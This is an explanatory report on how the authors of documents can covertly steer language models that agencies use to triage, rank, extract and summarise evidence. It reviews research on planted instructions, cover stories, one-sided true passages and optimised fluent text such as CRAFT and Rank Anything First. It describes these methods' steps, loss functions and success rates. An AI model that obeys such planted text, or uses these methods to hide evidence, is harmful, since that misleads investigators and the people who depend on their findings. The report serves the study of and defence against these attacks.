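# Covert manipulation of language models that triage, rank and extract facts from documents

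## How a document can influence the model that reads it

Language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text in answer to a request. Intelligence agencies, police forces and security teams have begun to use them to read documents. An organisation that holds a million collected messages cannot have a person read every one, so a model scores them for relevance, ranks them, sets most of them aside, extracts names, dates and places, and summarises what remains.

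Some of those documents come from the people under investigation, who can word a text in a way that shifts the model's score, selection, extraction or emphasis. This is covert manipulation if the text contains no open command to the model. Hijacking, the better-known problem, happens when someone plants an instruction in a document and the model carries it out instead of the task its user set. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

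### What agencies have disclosed

Agencies rarely reveal which model does which job, and the best-documented uses come from American law enforcement rather than espionage. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of its AI systems. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses commercially available language models, through a product of the contractor Palantir, to review and categorise incoming tips. A second Palantir tool, ELITE, uses generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department exempted ELITE from its stricter risk controls, reasoning that the tool outputs only standardised addresses and that these are not the main basis for decisions with significant effects. The tip-review tool is more exposed to manipulation because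 anybody can send in a tip, whereas officials write rap sheets and warrants. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department's law-enforcement uses also include triage of smartphone data and analysis of social media, though these may not involve language models.

FBI director Kash Patel wrote that AI helps "triage tips" every day at the bureau, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. FedScoop (2026) found that the Justice Department's 2025 inventory listed 50 AI uses of all kinds at the FBI, up from 19 a year earlier. In Axios' *How AI helped the FBI investigate the White House Correspondents' Dinner attack* (2026), the software company Exterro said that the FBI had used its evidence platform, which has a built-in AI assistant. Customers often use it to search messages on seized devices.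 The FBI declined to comment, so this account comes only from Exterro.

The intelligence agencies talk mostly about plans. In a speech, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would triage material, flag trends and help draft key judgments (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis added that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no person took part in writing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, already has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The NSA wants more help of this kind, and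 its cybersecurity chief expects AI to greatly shorten tasks that take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). In Britain, police forces are already adopting language models, write Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues in *LLM Evaluation* (2026), who list triaging intelligence and summarising material for charging decisions as possible uses.

### From the archive to the analyst

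In a hypothetical case, investigators of a smuggling ring hold 400,000 emails, chat logs and scanned papers. In one email, a shipping manager asks a colleague to relabel three crates and mentions a port, a consignee and a date. An analyst asks the system which documents concern the movement of controlled machine parts.

Retrieval comes first. A search program compares the question with the documents in the store and returns perhaps a few hundred candidates. If the email has too little in common with the question, it never reaches the analyst or any later stage. Language models may already be used at this point. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, a study of how seized computers and phones are examined, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) mention models that widen a keyword search to synonyms and slang or translate foreign-language chats.

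The system then gives each candidate a numerical relevance score, without showing which wording led to it. A low score for the email could mean either that the email has nothing to do with machine parts or that its author deliberately avoided mentioning them.

A reranker then reorders the short list of retrieved documents by their relevance to the query. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a search followed by a language model reranker in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. The order matters because only documents ranked above a cut-off, called the top-k, go to the analyst or the next model. With a cut-off of 20, the document ranked 21st goes to neither. A length limit can similarly exclude part of a document. Yin and colleagues cut every text in their tests at 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model never receives anything beyond such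 a limit.

Triage decides which items a human will see and which the system closes or sets aside. The model outputs a label, perhaps with a one-line reason. The label depends on the item itself, whereas a rank also depends on the other documents, so a weak document can still come near the top of a weak list. Once the model has labelled the email as routine freight correspondence, an analyst will see it only if somebody checks a sample of the closed items.

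Entity extraction turns the surviving text into structured records of people, organisations, places, dates and the links between them. The model might reduce the email to a row with two names, a port and a day in March. The row omits the hedges and the tone, so "probably the 14th, if the driver turns up" becomes 14 March. Other searches, maps and network charts then use the row, and their users may never open the email.

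The summary comes last and covers perhaps thirty documents in a few paragraphs. Many systems produce it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents fetched for that question and placed in its input. The summary is readable, but the analyst can't see from it how much of the original material dealt with each point, or any contradictions between documents that the model left out.

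How much the analyst recovers depends on how often they go back to the sources. Breitinger and colleagues point out that an examiner may see a case only through the model's output. They build their threat model around automation bias, the tendency to trust automated results and check them less than one's own work, so they count an induced error as a successful attack unless the model's warning is specific enough to direct the examiner to the error. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal that gives the author's own views, Pfaff (2026) likewise expects analysts under time pressure to accept AI-generated content uncritically. Neither work measures how often people accept a model's output without checking it.

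Real systems merge or skip some of these stages, and a single AI agent may run several of them. The order still matters to anyone who wants to interfere, because each stage works on what the previous one passed along. A small early change can therefore determine what every later reader gets.

### Four ways to rank

A language model can rank documents by four methods, which Yin and colleagues set out.

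In pointwise ranking, the model receives the query and one document and predicts a relevance score. This method often needs the model's internal probabilities, which the makers of proprietary models may not expose. In pairwise ranking, the model receives two documents and picks the more relevant one. This is precise but slow, because 100 documents make 4,950 pairs.

Listwise ranking gives the model the whole list of candidates and has it write out a new order. Its drawback is the amount of text the model has to generate. Setwise ranking has the model repeatedly pick the most relevant document from a small set, and a sorting procedure assembles the picks into a ranking. Yin and colleagues regard setwise ranking as the best compromise between quality and efficiency.

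Pointwise ranking has the model read each document separately, so a document can change only its own score. The other three methods place rival documents in the same input, so a sentence in one document can also affect how the model treats the others.

### What the author can and cannot do

An attacker who manipulates a document can only write, publish, send or store text that investigators may later collect. The attacker cannot change the model, the prompt that sets its task or the database that holds the collection. Breitinger and colleagues make the same distinction by separating four routes into an investigation: the evidence, the human examiner (by bribery or deception), the software tools and the model's training. They study only the evidence route because the others demand much stronger capabilities than a typical suspect has. They assume a rational attacker who wants to influence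 the findings. This may be the person under investigation, an accomplice, or a third party who hopes to frame or clear somebody.

Such a person has to put the text in place before the seizure or interception, and will usually never learn how it affected the model. A smuggler therefore can't refine the text by trial and error, as a marketer can by rewriting a web page, checking its position the next morning and trying again.

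Knowledge of the system can make up for some of that. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows only that an investigation might happen, one who knows roughly what kind of tool will read the material, and one who knows the product, its model and its prompts. A suspect can sometimes move from the first level to the third by correctly guessing which commercial forensic product will be used and studying a copy of the same version at home, since the product ships with the same prompts for every customer. The tip-processing tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement can be studied only in part this way. It uses commercially available models, which outsiders can use too, but they may not have access to the agency's prompts and categories.

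### Material from an adversary

Most people who write web pages aren't trying to deceive search engines. Some manipulate their text to attract traffic, but a user who distrusts one page can usually turn to another. Investigators have less choice. Breitinger and colleagues argue that in digital forensics the attacker controls the evidence by definition, and the examiner has a duty to read it closely. Before a laptop is seized, the suspect decides what its files contain, how they are organised and what their metadata (the hidden record of times, places and devices) shows, so the suspect often controls most of what the model will read.

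Security logs, which are automatic records of events on a computer system, are a milder case because the organisation that keeps them can trust most of their contents. But an intruder can supply some of the fields, such as the user name typed into a failed login. In a 2026 study, Pandey and Bhujang planted text in such fields of a log that a language model triages. Breitinger and colleagues contrast that setting with their own.

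Only some of the material collected for intelligence is text written by an adversary. The counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin lists, in *AI and Expertise*, recruited sources, satellite photographs and the intercepted communications of attack plotters. Whoever writes a message to an accomplice can alter it only so far to fool a model that might intercept it, because the accomplice must still be able to understand and act on it. Public posts and documents left to be found don't have this limit. Dover writes in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that the field has no mature way yet to avoid being "gamed".

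Calling the material "adversarial by definition" means treating all of it as possibly doctored, even though most of a seized mailbox will be receipts, newsletters and family news. Nobody can tell the genuine items from the doctored ones before reading them, and the investigators have given that reading to the model.

### A claim and an instruction

Breitinger and colleagues group the ways a person can interfere with evidence into five techniques, following a piece of evidence through an investigation. The person can destroy it, hide it, or obstruct its processing, for example with more text than the model can take in at once. Investigators knew these three methods long before language models existed. The other two techniques apply to evidence that reaches the reader intact.

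Modification means altering or fabricating content to lead the reader to a wrong conclusion, even though the reader is functioning normally. Examples include a doctored timestamp and a genuine receipt that a suspect plants to support a false alibi. Injection means that the content acts on the reader itself. When the reader is a language model, the content does this through an instruction that the model follows.

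In this taxonomy, hijacking corresponds to injection. Covert manipulation falls mostly under modification, but does not fit the category exactly, because an author may be able to change a document's ranking through vocabulary, length or arrangement while keeping every statement in it true. The taxonomy comes from forensics, where the concern is false evidence, so it is less useful for true evidence presented in a form that suits the author. The paper proposing the taxonomy also states that its experiments do not validate it.

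The same sentence can influence a model as an instruction or as evidence. Breitinger and colleagues give the example "this file has been verified irrelevant". A human examiner reads it as a rather suspicious claim and may ask who verified the file and when. A language model may take it as an order and drop the file, or it may weigh it with the other evidence and conclude that the file matters less. In both cases the file is missing from the results, and the analyst cannot tell from its absence which happened.

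This is why the taxonomy assigns labels by the effect on a particular reader, regardless of what the attacker did to the file. It also explains why the problem is hard to fix through engineering. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both as a single run of text, and defenders cannot fully predict whether it will treat a given sentence as a command or as data. They therefore cannot tell from the sentence alone which countermeasure applies, and detectors that search for instructions miss a plain false claim. In one experiment by Breitinger and colleagues, the planted note contained both a false statement about two photographs and an instruction to relabel them.

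Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reader: software tools that follow fixed rules, human examiners, and models. They use the term "perception gap" for cases where one reader can see content that another cannot. The simplest case is white text on a white page, where the examiner sees a blank space but the model receives the words. A subtler case is a photograph whose stored coordinates contradict the scene it shows. Examiners rarely compare the two in routine work. A model that receives both could, and the manipulation succeeds if the model resolves the conflict without mentioning it. Hijacking benefits a good deal from concealment, because an order addressed to a machine looks odd to a person. A false claim can often be left visible, because it looks like any other sentence in an email.

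### Four covert effects

Covert manipulation can change what the analyst receives in four ways, and the shipping manager's email shows each of them.

An author can word a document to raise or lower the relevance a model assigns to it. For example, a manager might refer vaguely to "the spare fittings we discussed" in an email, lowering it from 12th to 60th place in the ranking. An accomplice can get the same result by adding harmless documents about machine parts that rank above the email.

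Suppression removes the document from human view. For example, a document that describes a relabelling might say that the change corrects a clerical error, and that may be enough for the model to close the item at triage. Ranking a document below the cut-off for human review also suppresses it.

In altered extraction, the document is not filtered out, but the record made from it is wrong. The record may show a different port or the date of an earlier shipment, or it may merge the consignee with an innocent firm of a similar name. In a shift of emphasis, the summary states the facts correctly but plays down the important ones. For example, it may mention the email but open with three paragraphs on customs paperwork and give the crates half a sentence near the end.

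An analyst with time and a reason to look can compare a bad extraction or a slanted summary with its source. If the system suppresses a document, the analyst has no output to check, and only people who review what the system discarded are likely to find it.

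## Three views of how serious covert manipulation is

Researchers who study attacks on document-reading models disagree about which attacks are most worrying. Some think manipulative text that contains no commands is the more serious threat, because it gives defences nothing to detect. Others think planted instructions are still the more urgent danger, because they are easy to plant and can redirect the whole task. A third group doubts that effects measured in experiments persist in complete systems. The researchers don't sort themselves into these groups, which reflect differences of emphasis in their writings, and one paper can support two of the views. Most of them write about web search or computer security, so their arguments don't always apply to a seized mailbox.

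### Text without commands as the deeper threat

This view starts from the argument in *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) that most attacks on retrieval-augmented generation leave a "fingerprint", such as a false statement, an embedded instruction or strange wording that helps a passage get retrieved. Existing defences rely on these traces. Fact-checkers compare a passage with a trusted reference such as Wikipedia, while other detectors search for injected instructions or for words that take up an abnormal share of the model's attention. Some systems tell the model to read sceptically.

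The attacker Wu and Saxena describe leaves no such trace, adding only passages that are true, fluent and strongly on one side of a question. The system retrieves only a fixed number of passages, so these crowd out the others, and the model then gives a fair account of a one-sided selection. The attack doesn't take much skill either. An earlier method, Topic-FlipRAG, required the attacker to know the subject and edit documents already in the database. Here the attacker generates passages with a range of opinions, uses a program to score how strongly each one favors a side, and posts the most extreme where the system will collect them.

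Wu and Saxena study open-ended questions, such as whether governments should tighten carbon rules, which have no correct answer for a fact-checker to check against. Some of the questions analysts face do have a correct answer, such as which port the crates went through. But analysts also have to judge what a suspect intended or who was really in charge, and material that is true but one-sided could mislead them in these judgments.

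Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a related case about web search in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting content so that AI search systems select, cite or favour it. Honest and malicious publishers use the same methods, and Li and colleagues distinguish them by intent. A malicious rewrite can keep the original facts while playing up statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing. Good honest documents also have these features, so a filter that penalises these features removes good evidence too, which can hurt the answers about as much as the attack would. Li and colleagues also cite measurements in which AI search engines filtered out older kinds of search spam but let through text aimed at the model.

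The evidence closest to intelligence triage comes from computer security. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models triage alerts from a simulated company network. Fixed commands planted in attacker-controlled log fields rarely led a model to close an alert. Cover stories, which are plausible innocent explanations in text the attacker controls, worked far more often. One example is a note that the company's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Canale had instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but a model can follow that instruction and still be misled by a cover story, which gives it false information rather than a command.

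*ALIBI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the triage of suspicious programs. A model can reject a prompt injection that tells it to classify a file as harmless, but a coherent cover story about what the file is for is harder to reject, because weighing such explanations is part of the model's job. In tests on three leading models, cover stories worked where prompt injections failed entirely.

These papers describe two rather different problems. The passages in Wu and Saxena's attack are true, so checking them will never expose it. A cover story is usually a lie, so someone could expose it by asking the engineers about the debugging tool. A verification defence in *ALIBI* substantially weakened the attack but did not stop it. Checking a smuggler's claim that a relabelling corrected a clerical error requires the original shipping record, which investigators may not have.

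Canale's comparison also gives cover stories an advantage. The commands were fixed strings, but a model wrote each cover story for the specific case and could try again after seeing the verdict, which a suspect usually cannot do.

### Planted instructions as the more pressing danger

The opposing argument begins with how little effort an attack can take. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ranking Blind Spot* that earlier attacks on ranking models needed access to the model's internals, many trial queries or a resource-intensive imitation of the target system. Their own attack needs only a short instruction added to one document, with no optimisation beforehand. In forensic experiments by Breitinger and colleagues, plain text on a disk image was enough, without concealment or a software exploit.

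Qian and colleagues test two versions of the attack. One replaces the task, so that the model reports which document contains a certain marker instead of comparing relevance. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marked document counts as the most relevant. An attacker can use the second version without knowing which ranking method the system uses, which would help a suspect who doesn't know what software an agency runs.

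A command can also change how the model handles every other document in the same input, whereas a cover story mainly affects how the model judges the thing it explains. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, warns investigators who work from public sources about commands to omit certain names, treat a source as reliable or stop looking for contradictions. In one scenario, an investigator gives a model a hundred pages of forum posts, PDFs and chat exports and gets back a tidy list of key actors and dates that omits the one post that contradicts the story. The team may then collect information about the wrong person. Dekens sharply distinguishes such commands from content that tries to persuade, but a good cover story could produce the same tidy but misleading summary.

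In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, because models do not keep instructions and data apart. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges. He therefore advises developers to limit what the model can do, and to consider not using one where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

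Restricting a model's privileges and network access helps less in triage than in most other uses. Breitinger and colleagues point out that it protects the workstation but not the investigation's conclusion. A model that can only label documents "relevant" or "irrelevant" has almost no privileges, but a suspect who controls that label can still change the conclusion.

Practitioners seem to share the concern. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten biggest risks in applications built on language models. In August 2026, prompt injection topped the list for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP admits that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. It says few successful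 attacks reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried.

The ranking supports this view less than it appears to, because Infosecurity Magazine defines prompt injection broadly, as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A successful cover story arguably fits that definition too, so a practitioner who ranks prompt injection first may not think that commands are worse than text without commands.

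### Effects that shrink in complete systems

Many of the striking results come from tests that put the altered document straight into the model's input. In practice a search program has to find it first. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO research, breaks the chance that an AI search system cites a source into three parts:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, if search runs) × Pr(cited, if retrieved)

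Suppose the system always searches and a rewrite raises the last factor from 0.2 to 0.3. A test that starts with the document already retrieved would show a 50 per cent gain. But if the new wording matches fewer queries and retrieval falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall chance drops from 0.10 to 0.09.

*SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment that puts search and reranking back in, found that rewriting only the body text reduced visibility at every stage. Retrieval declined most when the rewrite replaced common words with technical or unusual ones. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), most rewriting methods had little effect, and the gains shrank as more publishers adopted them.

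Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published rewritten pages for invented products and asked three commercial AI search systems to rank them. Part of the overall gain from rewriting survived, and one method did best on all three systems, but the systems often disagreed about which version of a product was best. The researchers supplied the web addresses, so the systems didn't have to find the pages among everything else online.

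Canale's work supports both this view and the first. In the full version of the alert system, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to a person without using the model. An attacker using cover stories tried to hide a few attacks from this version and failed each time, because each attack had also set off an alert that the attacker could not influence.

The other part of this view is that some alarm about manipulation may be unwarranted. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots often repeated false claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by filling the web with material for them to absorb. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence for this. The chatbots they tested cited those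 websites almost only when asked about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered, gaps the researchers call data voids.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that exaggerating the threat does harm too. Kremlin campaigns already overstate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Panic about disinformation can lower trust in credible media, raise support for repressive policies, and distract from more ordinary misuse of AI, such as writing phishing messages. The researchers call their audit preliminary and accept that someone could deliberately create a data void.

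The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* replies that the few failures fall in exactly the gaps Russia is trying to fill. The audit also came before a 2026 leak from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The leaked documents described plans to use reference sites and fake think tanks to shape what AI systems treat as reliable. They are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that the plan worked.

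Some of this reassurance doesn't apply to investigations. An analyst asks narrow questions about events that few documents describe, so nearly all of a smuggling ring's mailbox is a data void. The smuggler also doesn't face many competitors using the same trick. And a suspect may want a document to go unnoticed, so the loss of visibility in *SAGEO Arena*, which is a failure for a publisher, could be a success for the suspect. Canale's result applies better, since a suspect who hides one email may not control the port's records or the other party's phone.

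### The disputed questions

The most basic disagreement is whether text without commands influences models as much as commands do. Qian and colleagues found commands highly effective against ranking models, especially the more capable ones. Canale and *ALIBI* found that commands mostly or entirely failed in triage where cover stories succeeded. The tasks differ, and Canale used newer models than Qian and colleagues, so either difference could explain the conflicting results. A fair test would try both kinds of text on the same model and documents, with equal effort on each.

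It is also unclear how often the effect reaches the final output. Sceptics reasonably want measurements at the end of the process, because a later stage can cancel an earlier gain. But later stages can make up for a suppressed document only if the same facts appear elsewhere.

Wu and Saxena say that existing defences get little or no signal from this kind of text, and so do Li and colleagues. But both teams built their own defences and report good results. Commands are also hard to filter. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

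Finally, defences may penalise honest documents. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that a strict filter against promotional text could penalise small publishers who are describing their products honestly. Investigators face a similar problem with explanations. An honest shipping manager who relabels three crates after a clerical error will write much the same email as the smuggler. If the system flags every such explanation as suspicious, analysts will have to review all of these emails themselves, although they adopted triage because they couldn't read everything.

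## Moving a document up or down a ranking

Ranking makes it easy to compare commands with fluent text that contains no command, because the effect is the number of places a document moves. In tests so far, commands have had the stronger and more reliable effect. But fluent text can also lift a document from the middle of a long list into the top ten, sometimes with a single added sentence that looks ordinary.

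### What a command achieves

Qian and colleagues tested two attacks, one replacing the task and the other redefining relevance, on passages from two standard search benchmarks, TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. They had each model rank the original passages, then added the attack command to a passage the model had not preferred and had it rank them again. With the larger models, the altered passage came first more than 99% of the time in many tests. They attribute this both to the familiar problem of models mixing content with instructions and to the models' failure to keep their original criteria when instructions conflict.

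These were small contests. In pairwise ranking the passage had one rival, and in the other two methods it had three.

Yin and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale, with 4,096 ranking tasks for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset. The table gives their success rates on the 2019 benchmark when the command was at the end of the passage. In each cell, the first figure is for the attack that replaces the task and the second is for the attack that redefines relevance.

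| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% / 8% | 87% / 84% | 22% / 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% / 95% | 90% / 96% | 55% / 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% / 71% | 95% / 91% | 93% / 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 55% / 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 40% / 100% |

Replacing the task works best in pairwise ranking, where the new question (which passage contains the marker?) takes the same form of answer as the original. It is less reliable when the model has to write out a full ranking. Redefining relevance works with all three methods, at least on the larger models.

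Larger models are generally easier to hijack, probably because a model that is good at following instructions also follows the wrong ones. The trend has exceptions. The redefinition attack succeeded in 75% of pairwise tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but in only 3% on the next size up. Yin and colleagues also point out that in a web-search case study by Qian's team, the larger of two Llama models was more resistant.

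The command's position in the passage matters more than Qian and colleagues thought. Moving the redefinition command from the end to the beginning cut its pairwise success on Qwen3-32B from 95% to 58%. In setwise ranking, commands at the end usually did better by 10 to 20 points, although the gap depended on the model and the attack. Document length seems to matter too. Success was highest on a collection whose documents average 50 words, and Yin and colleagues suggest that longer documents dilute the command. If they are right, a command would work better in a chat message than in a long report.

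Two models from the older Flan-T5 family followed the commands in only about 3% of pairwise and setwise tests. Their listwise score of zero isn't evidence of resistance, because they failed to produce valid lists even without an attack. Flan-T5 models have an encoder-decoder design, which reads the whole input in both directions before generating an answer. Most current language models are decoder-only and process each token using only the tokens before it. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions gives less weight to whatever comes last, and that training on texts with missing passages may have taught the Flan-T5 models to detect material that doesn't fit, but they tested neither explanation.

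### When a successful attack changes nothing

The attack success rate shows how often the altered document wins, but not how much worse the results become for the person reading them. For that, Yin and colleagues use nDCG@10, which measures ranking quality over the first ten results, where 1 is the ideal order. Each relevant document earns a credit that shrinks as its rank gets worse. The score is the sum of these credits divided by the sum that the ideal order would earn. If documents are simply relevant or irrelevant, the credit at rank r is:

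credit = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

This gives 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4.

Suppose an archive holds three relevant documents, and the system ranks them 1 to 3. Together they contribute 2.13, which is the ideal total, so the score is 1.0. If an attacker gets one irrelevant document to the top, the relevant documents move down to ranks 2 to 4 and contribute 1.56, so the score falls to 1.56 / 2.13, or about 0.73. If the attacker instead moves an irrelevant document from rank 9 to rank 5, past other irrelevant ones, the score stays at 1.0, even though a study that counts every rise as a success would count this one.

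Yin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a fuller system. A keyword search picked 1,000 candidates, and a language model reranked the best 100 by the setwise method. The researchers planted a command in every irrelevant candidate. Average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295, below the 0.506 that the keyword search achieved alone. Under attack, most of these systems would have done better without the language model. Commands at the end of a document did more damage on 14 of the 15 models.

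The larger Flan-T5 model scored 0.695 without an attack and about the same with one. Qwen3-14B had the best score without an attack, 0.746, but fell to between 0.14 and 0.25 under attack. On this benchmark, an investigator who chose Flan-T5 over Qwen3-14B would have given up about 0.05 of ranking quality in exchange for near-immunity to these two commands. Flan-T5 might not resist commands written specifically for it.

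nDCG@10 fell much further on the 2019 benchmark than on DBpedia, the collection with the very short documents, even though commands succeeded more often on DBpedia. This compares only two collections, but it fits the arithmetic above.

Yin and colleagues call their conditions unrealistic, since the attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to alter all of them. A suspect who fills a laptop before its seizure comes closer to meeting these conditions than a web publisher, because the suspect controls most of the files. But a command in every file would be hard to miss once an examiner opened a few.

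For an investigator, nDCG@10 can also make an attack look milder than it is. Suppose ten relevant documents fill the first ten places and a newsletter replaces the one at rank 10. The score falls only from 1 to 0.94, but if the missing document is the shipping manager's email about the crates, the investigation may have lost its best evidence.

### Optimised text, from gibberish to sentences

Commands are easy to write, but a person who opens the document can recognise them. In other work, a program chooses the added text based on its effect on the ranking.

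In an early method, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used a program that repeatedly swapped tokens in a product description for others that made the model more likely to list that product first. According to *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), such methods tend to produce nonsensical strings, which a filter can catch by measuring perplexity. Perplexity is a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model, and gibberish scores higher than natural prose.

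Tang and colleagues added two penalties to keep the text inconspicuous. Their program looks for text that makes the following total as small as possible:

E = 50 × E(rank) + 1 × E(fluency) + 5 × E(words)

The first term is small if the model is likely to begin its answer with the target product. The second is small if the model assigns a high probability to each token given the ones before it. The third penalises giveaway words such as "recommend" and "top choice". Words cannot change by small steps, so the program adjusts a table of scores, one for every possible token at every position. It does this 2,000 times, adding some random noise to avoid getting stuck, and then converts the table into words. Calculating each adjustment requires access to the ranking model's internal workings, which an attacker can get only if the model's makers publish them.

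Tang and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each ranking 8 or 10 products. The target product's average rank was between about 1.5 and 2.5. Perplexity on one of the two product collections was between 51 and 110, a big improvement on the earlier method's figure of more than 2,000, but the published samples still contain broken words and sentences with no clear point. The effect was also fragile. In one case, changing a single word took a product from first place to no mention at all.

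Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, got closer to normal prose with a method called Rank Anything First. (One researcher, Xiyang Hu, worked on both methods.) It writes the added text one token at a time. At each position it uses the model's internals to shortlist 512 candidates, then calculates exactly how each would affect the ranking and the readability, and picks one with a little randomness. The weight on readability changes from word to word:

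w(read) = β × (Hmax − H) / Hmax

Here H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, Hmax is its maximum possible value, and β is a constant. The method chooses the natural word when the context almost determines it and H is low, but can choose the word that most improves the document's ranking when many words would fit.

With ten products in random order, an unaltered product should average rank 5.5. Adding thirty tokens brought the target to an average between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product. Perplexity was between 11 and 29. Extra length did not explain the gain, because text optimised only for readability left the target at 5.8. Text optimised only for rank brought it to 5.0, and text optimised for both brought it to 3.7. Fluency apparently made the attack more effective as well as harder to notice. Xing and colleagues attribute the greater effectiveness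 partly to a more stable search.

Xing and colleagues also re-tested StealthRank and got much worse results than Tang and colleagues had reported. Its targets had average ranks between 4.3 and 7.3, in several cases worse than with no manipulation. Xing and colleagues say that the original tests always put the target last in the list. Tang and colleagues say that they did this only while optimising the text and used random positions for the evaluation. The two papers don't resolve this disagreement, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure from this literature.

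Text that Xing and colleagues optimised on one open model worked almost as well on three others, with average ranks between 3.3 and 3.9. On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, the average rank was 5.76, no better than the 5.5 expected by chance. They call this partially effective because StealthRank did slightly worse.

The content of the fluent text also matters. One sample includes the claim that a book won the Pulitzer Prize. The program could produce this claim because the method doesn't reward truth, and a human reader who believed it might also move the book up the list. In such a case, the ranking model weighs a false statement much as it should weigh a true one. The attack therefore closely resembles the cover stories that Canale used in alert triage.

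Xing and colleagues report that the program sometimes settled on the same stock phrases for quite different products. A defender could find these phrases with a simple search for wording repeated across documents.

### Training a model to write the sentence

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, removed the need for access to the ranking model's internals. With their system, CRAFT, the attacker sends queries to a ranker and uses only the order of the results to train a language model that writes one promotional sentence for a given query and document.

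In the first of three training stages, an open language model reads a query and its top five results and proposes sentences to insert into a low-ranked passage. A program tries each sentence at several positions, has the ranker score the altered passage, and returns the most successful sentences to the model to improve. This runs for up to five rounds. Each sentence must not contain or answer the query, but it must include at least five key terms from the query and the top results. In the second stage, the researchers train a model to imitate the best sentences.

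The third stage teaches the model to tell a near miss from a success. For each passage the researchers pair the sentence that achieved the best rank within the first ten (s⁺) with the one that came closest but failed (s⁻). Training then minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

π is the probability that the model would write the sentence, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the model must prefer the winner. The loss falls as the successful sentence becomes more probable relative to the failed one. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, this stage raised the share of mid-ranked targets that reached the top ten from 26% to 45%.

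The target passages started between ranks 51 and 100. On the two TREC benchmarks, about 80% of them reached the top ten. Passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000 reached the top ten in 22% of cases on MS MARCO and in more than half on TREC. The inserted text averaged about 20 tokens, and the original text stayed unchanged. The altered passages read slightly more naturally than the originals, as measured by perplexity.

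All of these figures come from the ranker used in training, a small model built only for search. A more informative test used RankZephyr, a listwise reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. In that test, 19% of the mid-ranked targets reached the top ten on MS MARCO, and 41% to 42% did on TREC. For targets from the bottom of the list, the figures were 6% and 24%. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms put less than 1% of mid-ranked targets into RankZephyr's top ten, so few of the targets are likely to have ranked that high before the attack. The RankZephyr results show that ordinary-looking text can shift a language model reranker, and they are better evidence of this than the product tests because the lists were long and the attack had not been tuned to that model.

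Bigdeli and colleagues say that CRAFT needs no access to the ranker after training, but their procedure for new documents uses the ranker to score several versions and keep the best. The results on the training ranker therefore partly reflect this selection. The transfer results are the relevant ones for a smuggler who cannot query the agency's system.

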